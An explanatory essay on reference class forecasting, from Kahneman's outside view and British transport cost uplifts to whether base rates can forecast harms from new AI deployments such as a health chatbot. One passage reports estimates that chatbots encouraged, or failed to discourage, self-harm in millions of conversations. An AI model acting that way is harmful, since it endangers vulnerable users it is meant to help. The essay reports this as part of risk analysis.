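# Can reference class forecasting predict the harms of novel AI deployments?

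## What is reference class forecasting?

Reference class forecasting is a method of predicting how a new undertaking will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar past ones, which make up the reference class. Psychologists proposed the idea in the 1970s, and planners later made it into a routine for estimating the cost of roads, railways and bridges. Several governments now use it for that purpose. Whether it can also predict the harm that a new AI system will do to people and institutions is much less settled.

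Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from the record of similar past cases. Suppose a national health service plans to put a chatbot on its website that takes patients' symptoms and advises them to rest at home, book an appointment or go to hospital. Some of the advice will be wrong and some patients will be harmed, so the officials in charge want to know roughly how many before releasing it. They could test the chatbot on invented patients, count its mistakes and work out what a patient would do after each one. To use reference class forecasting, they would instead set aside the details of this chatbot and look up how often telephone nurse lines, online symptom checkers and earlier medical chatbots gave advice that hurt someone.

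### The inside view and the outside view

The case for ignoring a project's particulars, at least at first, is that people forecast badly even when they know the project well. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. According to his article *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team met every Friday for about a year and produced an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman then asked all the members to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

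One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development, and Kahneman asked him how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the current team slightly below average. Minutes earlier, his guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

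Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Someone taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the number of chapters, the pace so far and the skill of the team, while someone taking the outside view asks how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman says the members guessed badly because they extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were the easier ones and were written when enthusiasm was highest. They did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and tangles with officials that later delayed the work, because nobody could have named those events in advance. Each such event is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A forecaster who takes the outside view does not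 have to list the mishaps, because past teams' completion times already include the delays from theirs.

Kahneman acknowledges that the story is weak evidence. He calls the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years a fluke, and Fox was working from memory. But he claims that a well-chosen reference class puts the forecast in the right region, and that the forecaster should start from that forecast and then adjust for whatever is special about the case.

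### From a 1977 report to British transport policy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the theory behind reference class forecasting in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report to the US Defense Department's research agency on how to improve expert forecasts. They separated "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about the outcomes of similar cases. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and distributional information is available. They called the resulting tendency to underestimate how long projects take the "planning fallacy", and noted that it often persists even when underestimates carry a penalty.

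They also offered a formula for combining the two kinds of information. Suppose a publisher's hunch is that a new novel will sell 12,000 copies, while novels of its type sell 4,000 on average. The corrected forecast is

average + ρ × (hunch − average),

where ρ is the correlation between the publisher's past hunches and actual sales. A publisher with no records can estimate ρ by asking how often he would pick the better seller from two manuscripts. If the answer is 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast drops to 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. With ρ at zero the hunch is worthless and the class average is the best forecast; with ρ at one the publisher can forget the class. The outside view therefore deserves more weight the less a forecaster can learn from the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically,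 and tests against finished projects came only decades later.

Kahneman developed the idea further with Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy. A glossary on the forum site GreaterWrong lists their 1993 article, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, as an early use of the terms inside and outside view. In July 2003 they adapted the procedure for executives in the *Harvard Business Review*. Bent Flyvbjerg (2003), a planning researcher, replied in the same journal that they had underrated a second source of bad forecasts: promoters who deliberately "cook" the numbers to get a venture started. The outside view corrects for both sources because it starts from what past projects actually cost, but promoters who profit from a low estimate have little reason to use it.

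The British government adopted the principle behind reference class forecasting in 2003, when HM Treasury added an explicit adjustment for optimism to the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* instructs appraisers to base the adjustment on data from past or similar projects, and provides generic percentages for those who have no better data. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to produce such data for transport. Flyvbjerg regards their June 2004 guidance as the first practical use of reference class forecasting.

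### The three steps

For that guidance Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, reduced the method to three steps.

The forecaster first chooses the reference class, which must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg sorted transport projects into roads, rail, and "fixed links" (bridges and tunnels), because cost overruns differed much more between these groups than within them. The choice is often harder. In their 2003 steps, reprinted in *The outside view* on jasoncollins.blog, Lovallo and Kahneman describe a chemical plant with a new processing technology. It may have more in common with other plants built on untried processes than with plants that make the same product.

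The second step is to build the distribution of outcomes. For each finished project, Flyvbjerg subtracted the cost estimated at approval from the final cost, in constant prices, and expressed this overrun as a percentage of the estimate. He then ranked the projects from smallest to largest overrun. The rail class had 46 projects from eight countries. The overrun was 33% or less in 40% of them and 57% or less in 80%.

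In the third step the forecaster places the new project in the distribution. Unless there is strong evidence that it differs from the rest, the forecaster treats it as a typical member, and its sponsors decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept. The class then yields the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate. If the sponsors accept a 20% risk, the uplift is the overrun that only 20% of past projects exceeded:

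budget = estimate × (1 + uplift).

The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering consultants Ove Arup reviewed Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006), the promoter had put the base cost at £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost at two levels of risk, 50% and 20%. The rest of the table uses the same calculation for the other levels.

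| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail | Edinburgh budget (base £255m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | £357m |
| 40% | 24% | 45% | £370m |
| 30% | 27% | 51% | £385m |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | £400m |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | £428m |

The lower the risk in the table, the more it costs to reduce it further. Lowering it from 50% to 40% costs Edinburgh about £13 million, and lowering it from 20% to 10% costs £28 million. Flyvbjerg suggests the 50% level for a funder with many projects, where savings on one can cover losses on another, and the 10% to 20% levels for a single project with no reserve. The promoter's 25% margin looks small on this evidence, since at most 40% of past rail projects would have stayed within it.

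The figures have weak points. Only three of the 46 rail projects were British, and Flyvbjerg had too few light rail lines to test whether trams belong in the class, so he included them by judgment. He could use only projects whose managers had kept and released their cost data. Managers with bad overruns had a motive to withhold theirs, so he concluded that his uplifts were probably too low. The bottom row depends on the four or five worst projects in the class. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the third step involves intuition and can let optimism back in, so he advises planners to lower an uplift only on firm evidence that they have reduced the risk, and Arup saw no such evidence in Edinburgh.

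### Base rate, calibration and the Brier score

The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurred in the reference class. As Fox remembered it, the base rate of abandoned textbooks was 40%. A base rate becomes a forecast when someone applies it to the next case, and forecasters need a way to check how good such forecasts are.

One check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Most people are poorly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. When weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's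 temperature, they missed at close to the stated rate. Kahneman and Tversky credit repetition and prompt feedback, because meteorologists see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the result within a day.

Calibration alone is a low bar, because a forecaster can reach it by quoting the base rate every time. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling cases apart. For events that either happen or do not, it is the average squared gap between forecast and result:

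Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Imagine ten chatbot deployments, one of which does serious harm. A forecaster who gives each a 10% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another who gives 60% to the harmful one and 5% to each of the others scores about 0.018, because she drew something useful from the details.

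Brier scores are misleading when events are rare. If one deployment in a thousand does serious harm, a forecaster who always puts the chance at zero scores 0.001, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the forecasts are useless as warnings. Always forecasting the base rate scores almost the same, so a Brier score for rare harms means little until one compares it with the score from that method.

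### Correcting an estimate and supplying one

Edinburgh's uplift corrected an existing estimate. Engineers had priced the tram line in detail, and the reference class supplied only the percentage by which such estimates tend to fall short. Kahneman and Tversky had observed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but fairly easy to compare by cost overrun, since overruns depend on how realistic the planners are, and planners in different fields make similar errors.

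The health service has no initial estimate of how many patients its chatbot will injure that a percentage could correct, so the reference class has to supply the estimate itself. The officials need to multiply a harm rate, the number of harms per conversation, by the exposure, the number of conversations they expect. To use invented figures, if they expect two million conversations in the first year, and past advice services did serious harm between once in a million contacts and once in ten thousand, the forecast is between 2 and 200 injured patients.

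Errors in the reference class affect the chatbot forecast much more than the tram budget. If the typical tram overrun were 60% instead of 40%, Edinburgh's £357 million budget would fall short by about an eighth, because most of the figure comes from the engineers' estimate. If the chatbot's true harm rate is ten times that of the older services, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

Kahneman and Tversky considered forecasting problems with different amounts of past data. A publisher has a long record of past novels, and their average sales provide a forecast for a new manuscript before any editor has formed a view of it. For questions such as when researchers would find a cure for leukemia, Kahneman and Tversky thought that little or no information about similar cases existed and that the expert had to reason from the case alone. They also discussed an intermediate problem, forecasting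 England's share of the world market for personalized urban transport systems in the year 2000, for which no direct record could exist in 1977. They suggested starting from England's shares of the markets for other advanced technologies and adjusting for the trend in its trade.

The chatbot is closest to that intermediate problem. Nurse lines and symptom checkers have histories, but the officials must judge how far these apply to the chatbot. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a reference class is harder to find for new technologies, and recommends the method most strongly for projects that are new to the people planning them but use technology that others know well. That describes a hospital buying a chatbot that other hospitals have run for years, but not the first health service to release one.

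## How well has it worked for infrastructure and policy?

Most of the evidence on reference class forecasting comes from transport, because British officials have used it there since 2003 and many of the projects are now complete. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, collected 39 of these projects and 68 comparable American ones that had not used the method. Governments approved all of them after 2003 and finished them before 2019, and each cost more than $100 million. The British projects went over budget by 5% on average, whereas large public projects in Britain had gone over by 38% before the reform. Park concluded that the method had delivered what its supporters promised.

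Some of that fall is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it.

### Britain before and after 2003

British departments keep project records for only about six years, so Park could not measure the older projects. The 38% comes from an earlier study that the engineering consultants Mott MacDonald did for the Treasury, *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). It covered 50 projects worth over £40 million each, including hospitals, prisons, defence systems and software.

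| | Before 2003 (Mott MacDonald) | After 2003 (Park) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50 | 39 |
| Types | Buildings, roads, rail, defence, software, outsourced services | Transport, mostly roads |
| Starting estimate | Early business case if government-funded, full business case if privately financed | Construction approval |
| Average overrun, government-funded | 47% | 4% |
| Average overrun, privately financed | 1% | 9% |
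| Average overrun, all projects | 38% | 5% |

The starting estimate probably matters most. Mott MacDonald compared the final cost of government-funded projects with an early business case, when planners had often not settled what they were building. Park started from the estimate at construction approval, after the design was complete, and acknowledges that much of the cost increase happens before then.

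*Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) assessed a newer study that Oxford Global Projects did for the Department for Transport, covering about 7,000 projects. Road projects in that study overran by an average of 48% when measured from the first business case and 22% when measured from the last. A later starting point can therefore halve the measured overrun with no improvement in forecasting.

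The privately financed projects are a rough check on this. Mott MacDonald measured their overruns from the full business case, the stage closest to Park's starting point, and found an average of 1%, while Park found 9%. So the improvement disappears when the starting points roughly match. The two figures don't show that forecasts got worse, because they come from only 11 and 8 projects and Mott MacDonald counted only the extra payments that fell on the government. They do suggest that a good deal of the drop from 47% to 4% comes from differences in how the two studies measured overruns.

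The uplift can explain only part of the drop. If estimates had stayed as poor as before 2003, final costs would still have come to 138% of what planners estimated. The 15% uplift that the 2004 guidance gave for roads at the 50% risk level would have raised the budget to 115% of the estimate, leaving an overrun of 138/115 − 1, or 20%. The rest of the drop, from 20% to 5%, must come from better estimates or a later starting point.

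Estimates may well have improved for other reasons. Mott MacDonald found that they were already improving during the 20 years before the reform, and credited risk management, closer cost monitoring and more careful definition of what each project was for. The government was also introducing "gateway" reviews, which a project had to pass before moving to its next stage. Park's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of reference class forecasting.

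The 5% average depends heavily on the worst of the 39 British projects, which overran by 176%. The average for the other 38 is below 1%. The median project finished about 5% under budget. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which would have included many of the worst.

### The comparison with the United States

Park added the American projects to check whether cost estimates had improved everywhere. American planners set these budgets by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random costs for the parts of a project and adds them up. The US Department of Transportation wants at least a 70% chance that a budget will be enough, whereas Britain's department accepts 50%. American budgets therefore had more slack and should have overrun less, but they overran by 7.7% on average, compared with 5.3% in Britain. Projects varied so widely that this gap could easily be due to chance.

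Park reports a statistically significant gap only after raising the British budgets to the 70% level. The adjustment makes every British budget about 10% larger, which is the ratio of the 2004 road uplifts for 30% and 50% risk (1.27/1.15 ≈ 1.10), and turns the average British overrun of 5.3% into an underrun of 4.7%. No British minister approved those larger budgets. The published p-value of 0.032 also corresponds to a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same means and standard deviations gives about 0.06.

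Calibration is the stronger part of the study. Of the 39 British projects, 62% stayed within budgets meant to hold half the time, a difference that could be luck with so few projects. American budgets were meant to hold 70% of the time but held only 53%, which is too large a miss for luck to explain. Reference class forecasting is a plausible reason why British planners had a fairly realistic idea of their risks and American planners did not, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

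The British government seems not to have compared the method's predictions with actual costs itself. In 2021 De Reyck and colleagues were still suggesting that Oxford Global Projects support its case with a statistical comparison of this kind, covering the period since 2004. They generally approved of the team's work and agreed that the outside view suits projects at an early stage. They also found that the Department for Transport was still recommending that planners add 200% to cost estimates for information technology projects at the first business case, when the new data pointed to 69%. They wrote that the old figure might no longer be accurate, "or perhaps never was".

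The 200% figure comes from the consultancy Mott MacDonald, which found that equipment and software projects had overrun by 214% on average. Mott MacDonald said at the time that a single project had greatly inflated that average, but the figure still shaped official guidance for almost two decades.

The wider record in government is not encouraging either. Ten years after the reform, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) described over-optimism as widespread. The report drew on all the office's past reports, so it covers much more than transport and is not a test of the method.

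### Testing the method on finished projects

Most other studies are hindcasts. The researcher takes finished projects, makes the forecast that reference class forecasting would have given at the start, and compares it with the final cost. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method, including many hindcasts, and found the results generally positive but mixed. The team included people from both sides of the debate, as Chantal Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg and Jeffrey Pinto has criticised the method in print.

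Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management*, is the hindcast most often cited in the method's favour. As Cantarelli and colleagues describe it, the study used archived construction data and four reference classes, from construction projects in general down to office finishing works. It compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best on accuracy, stability and timeliness. Its stability means little, because the method makes one forecast at the start and never changes it. The method's advantage also depended on the past projects being very similar to the new one.

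Other hindcasts in the review suggest where the method helps:

- On 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate forecasts before the design was ready. Once planners had a detailed design, simple regression models did better.
- In Iceland, a study of 110 transport projects found no good reason to adopt it. Icelandic estimates were already fairly accurate, so there was little to correct.
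- For an Australian roads authority, adding a reference class to the usual fixed contingency improved the forecasts. A detailed analysis of each project's risks did better still, although that comparison used few projects.
- On the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants, the results were mixed, and traditional methods sometimes won.

These studies usually compare the outside view with a weak alternative. Planners often just add a fixed contingency to the estimate, typically 10%, according to the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. The Turkish and Australian results suggest that the outside view loses its advantage once someone has done detailed work on the particular project.

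Park has a more basic objection to hindcasts. Governments had already completed these projects, so nobody had a reason to manipulate the forecast, whereas planners of a proposed project know that a high forecast may stop it. A hindcast shows how much information a reference class contains, but not what happens when people with a stake in the forecast use that class.

Better forecasts may also not lead to better decisions. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), whose work the review summarises, studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but because it adds the same large percentage to every project's estimated cost, it would also have stopped some that were worth building. Overall, it would not have improved the economic results.

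### A Danish railway

The most detailed account of the method failing comes from Denmark. In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the signals on the national railway, a budget that the rail agency had set with reference class forecasting. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) followed the project over several years. It went to plan at first, but in November 2015 the agency announced that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, finance chief and the project's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years the new managers disclosed that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project.

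Themsen argues that the method could not have removed the planners' biases, because a cost estimate always comes out of a network of people, their interests and their tools, and another statistical technique would only become part of that network.

One bad project cannot refute a probabilistic forecast, since a budget set at the 50% level should be exceeded half the time. Judging the method requires many projects, as in Park's calibration test. The Danish case does show that a cost forecast covers only cost. Managers who must stay within a budget can take longer or build less, and a record of cost overruns would miss most of what went wrong with the Danish signals.

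### The dispute over why projects overrun

Themsen's doubts are part of a wider and often bad-tempered argument. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl studied 258 transport projects and attributed the low cost estimates to either optimism or deliberate misrepresentation. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called this a false choice that ignores how governments procure large projects, and compared the conclusions to fake news.

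*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replied to the critics, who wanted to measure overruns from the signing of the contract. This gives smaller numbers than measuring from the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that measuring from the contract is right for judging builders, but that judging whether ministers knew what they were approving requires measuring from the decision to build. The critics had also cited five studies of American highways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that the projects in those studies cost a few million dollars on average, against $349 million in their own data, and that two of the studies had deliberately selected projects with overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 86% of projects in their data went over budget, compared with 95% in an Australian sample that Peter Love himself had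 published.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that large transport projects usually overrun, and their case is much stronger than their critics'. The cause is less clear. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods. Critics of the bias explanation also put more weight on complexity and unforeseeable events. Cantarelli and colleagues report that some studies have found estimators to be too pessimistic.

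The uplift is the same whatever causes the low estimates, but the cause matters when people can react to the forecast. A planner who knows that officials will add 40% can submit a lower estimate and still get the budget he wanted. Several studies in the 2025 review warn of this. Flyvbjerg has written that the method has little potential where political pressure is the main reason for low estimates. Kahneman, in correspondence with Park in 2015, was more hopeful, as long as an independent body checks the numbers. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman, but they cannot settle the question because nobody knows how many of the 39 estimates were dishonest.

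### Forecasting conflicts and world events

Outside construction, forecasters seldom have hundreds of finished cases with known final figures. Two studies of political and commercial forecasting tested looser versions of reference class forecasting.

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between countries over river water. For each conflict, the experts chose from a short list of possible outcomes. Some used only their judgment. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and noted which outcome on the list it matched. Green and Armstrong then turned these ratings into a forecast, whereas in ordinary reasoning by analogy the same person recalls a case and decides what it implies.

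Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who came up with at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

The gain is large for a procedure that takes so little effort, but with 46% correct, most of the forecasts were still wrong, and the sample was only eight conflicts. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because experts with several relevant cases in mind may also know more about conflicts in general. Their analogies also came from memory, and people tend to remember unusual cases better than ordinary ones, whereas a planner using a proper reference class works from a list that somebody else compiled.

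Forecasting tournaments provide a larger test. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of competitions, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers put probabilities on world events. The organisers gave some volunteers a training module that took less than an hour, and one of its first lessons was to look for a comparison class and start from its base rate. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% lower (better) than those of the untrained ones. A forecaster who would otherwise score 0.20 would therefore score between about 0.18 and 0.19.

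The improvement is small but consistent, and it appeared on questions with no obvious reference class. It can't all be credited to comparison classes, because the module also taught people to update their forecasts, use statistical models and review their mistakes, and the experiment tested the module as a whole. Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts mattered to later work.

### Conditions behind the successes

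The method has done best where forecasters had many completed cases, as British road planners did. The software class was so small that one disastrous project could set the official uplift, and forecasters could not get a clear answer from the nine nuclear plants. Even in Green and Armstrong's experiment, the most accurate experts were among those who could name more than one similar conflict.

The successes also had a single measure that everyone accepted. Planners can compare a Danish bridge with a British one by percentage overrun, and a tournament question has a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Agreeing on a measure can still be hard. The same roads overran by 48% or 22% depending on the starting estimate, and a good part of the 2018 dispute was about which estimate to use.

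Transport forecasters also knew the direction of error. About nine in ten projects go over budget, so raising the estimate nearly always improves it, even if the exact percentage is off. Where errors did not run strongly in one direction, as in Iceland, the method helped little. Tournament forecasters could not make a similar correction because nobody could say in advance whether their probabilities were too high or too low.

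Transport planners lack the quick feedback that forecasting tournaments provide. Tournament questions typically close within months, so forecasters soon learn how they did and can adjust. A railway takes years to build, and the first careful comparison of British budgets with final costs appeared 18 years after the reform. The 200% uplift for technology projects was in use for nearly as long before anyone checked it against a large set of new cases.

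## What changes when the outcome is social harm?

Officials who forecast the cost of a railway know they are forecasting a sum of money, and once the line is finished, the accounts show what it cost.

The health service has no initial estimate to correct, and it will never get a final count of the patients its chatbot injured. A patient who stays at home on the chatbot's advice and gets worse may blame the illness and tell nobody. Even if every such patient complained, officials would have to decide which complaints count as harm.

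### Deciding what to count

Lists of the harms that AI systems cause keep growing. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a scale for rating the severity of AI incidents, has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights. Ten come from an older scheme by a Georgetown University research centre. The three that MIT added are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation. Records that used the older scheme had no column for psychological harm, so a forecaster could not have read a base rate for it directly from them.

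*The AI risk repository* (2024) compared existing lists of AI risks with a combined list of 24 types. The average list covered 8 of them and the fullest covered 20, so a forecaster who starts from a single list will probably leave out most types of harm, in effect forecasting that they won't happen. Regulators can avoid some of this by collecting reports of any serious damage, whatever its cause, because they then don't have to name each harm in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this as a benefit of adverse event reporting, but the reports only arrive after the harm has happened.

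Forecasters also can't simply add different kinds of harm together. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT's ratings of 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 severity scores, covering direct, indirect and inferred effects for each of ten kinds of harm. To reduce these to one number, somebody must decide how many leaked medical records are as bad as a death. Railway planners avoid that choice because they can add the costs of steel and wages in the same currency. A harm forecaster can avoid it by forecasting each kind of harm separately, but then has fewer past cases for each.

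### Harms without an event

Some harms are discrete events, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Others are diffuse and build up over many uses, with no single event that marks them.

Even harms with identifiable victims can be hard to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems of running a public catalogue of AI failures. One entry is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The editors could not establish when the harm began or ended, and it was unclear whether to record one incident or one for each family. That choice could enormously change a harm rate based on such records.

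*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a similar problem with the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the millions of images together would score 4 or 5. California's frontier AI law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up such cases. European financial firms must count computer failures with the same root cause together.

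Job loss may involve no distinct event, such as a dismissal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job loss in payroll records covering millions of American workers. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from dismissals. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while terminations had also declined. A graduate who gets no interview can't know whether AI was the reason. Economists can't be sure either, because the American gap shrinks after controlling for education and some of it began before generative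 AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

Loss of trust is harder still to trace. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) warns that people who see misleading AI content may come to doubt whole news outlets and unrelated work by humans. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot. The chatbot may have caused the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Li and colleagues use research on social media to suggest how such harms could develop, but acknowledge that this does not prove chatbots cause them.

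A list of incidents is a poor source of base rates for diffuse harms. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker are about socioeconomic or environmental harm, and MIT says its scale misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement. A forecaster who used those 24 cases to estimate the threat to jobs would find almost none. Earlier technologies whose effects economists have measured in payroll data and surveys would be a more useful reference class.

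### Exposure and the harm rate

For harms that somebody can count, the basic forecast is

expected harms = exposure × harm rate.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show why the rate and the total need separate estimates. They estimated that Americans seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these bad replies therefore grew by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%, and someone who saw only the totals would think chatbots had become more dangerous. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. They also count bad replies, most of which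 may injure nobody.

An invented example shows how a forecast from past cases works. Suppose the health service finds records of three earlier symptom-checking tools:

| Tool (invented) | Uses | Serious harms | Harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 million | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 million | 9 | 4.5 |
| All three | 4 million | 12 | 3 |

The pooled harm rate is 12 harms in 4 million uses, or 3 per million. If the officials expect 10 million uses of the new assistant over five years, they should expect 10 × 3 = 30 serious harms.

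The uncertainty around 30 depends on why the three tools differ. If every tool has the same true rate and the differences are due to chance, the number of harms follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. Its standard deviation is the square root of the mean, √30 ≈ 5.5, so the total would probably be between 19 and 41.

Now suppose that some tools really are more dangerous than others. A common way to model this is to draw each tool's rate from a gamma distribution, a curve that never goes below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. With a mean of 3 per million and a "shape" of 3 (a lower shape means more variation between tools), the variance of the total is

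30 + 30²/3 = 330,

which gives a standard deviation of about 18. The 30 in the sum comes from luck and the other 300 from not knowing what kind of tool the new assistant is. Nine times in ten the total would be between about 7 and 65. The chance of 60 or more harms is about 7%, whereas if all tools had the same rate it would be about one in a million.

Three tools are too few to show which assumption is right. Even if they all had the same true rate, luck would produce differences this large about a quarter of the time. It is safer to assume that rates vary, since the tools have different designs and users. A larger deployment doesn't make the forecast much more precise, because luck averages out over millions of uses but the officials still don't know the assistant's own harm rate.

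### What a clean pilot proves

The officials might prefer to ignore the older tools and try the assistant on a small group first. Suppose they run a pilot of 100,000 uses and nobody comes to harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications.

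For the pilot, the limit is 3/100,000, or 30 per million. At that rate, 10 million uses would cause 300 harms, so the clean pilot does not rule out a total ten times the forecast from the older tools. A clean pilot also does little to distinguish good tools from bad ones. The chance of no harms in a pilot of this size is 90% for tool A and 64% for tool C, whose rate is 4.5 times as high. To lower the limit to 3 per million, the officials would need a million uses without a harm.

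The officials should not use 300 as their forecast, because it is a limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. They recommend using everything known about the likely rate, which here would include evidence from the three older tools.

Developers of language models face a much larger gap between testing and use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries would almost certainly not appear in the evaluation, but would happen thousands of times a day after release. Pilot participants may also ask different questions from the general public.

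### When a few events dominate the total

The example so far treats all harms as equally bad. If they are not, the forecast needs another term:

total harm = exposure × harm rate × average severity.

The average is hard to estimate when the outcome is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 harms in 100 injure one patient and the other injures 1,000, perhaps because nobody notices a faulty update for a weekend. The average harm then injures about 11 patients, so the expected total for 30 harms is about 330 injuries. But the health service has a record of only 12 harms, and there is an 89% chance that none of them was large. In that case the officials would conclude that each harm injures one patient and forecast 30 injuries.

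Knowing the true average of 330 injured patients would not help them much, because the assistant would almost certainly injure either about 30 patients, with a probability of 74%, or more than 1,000.

In this example a longer record would eventually give the right average, but for some outcomes no realistic record is long enough. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate that when a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. With still heavier tails, which they think pandemic deaths have, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of the record never settles on a value however long the record gets. Cost forecasters met a mild form of this problem when one project greatly inflated Mott MacDonald's figure for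 equipment and software.

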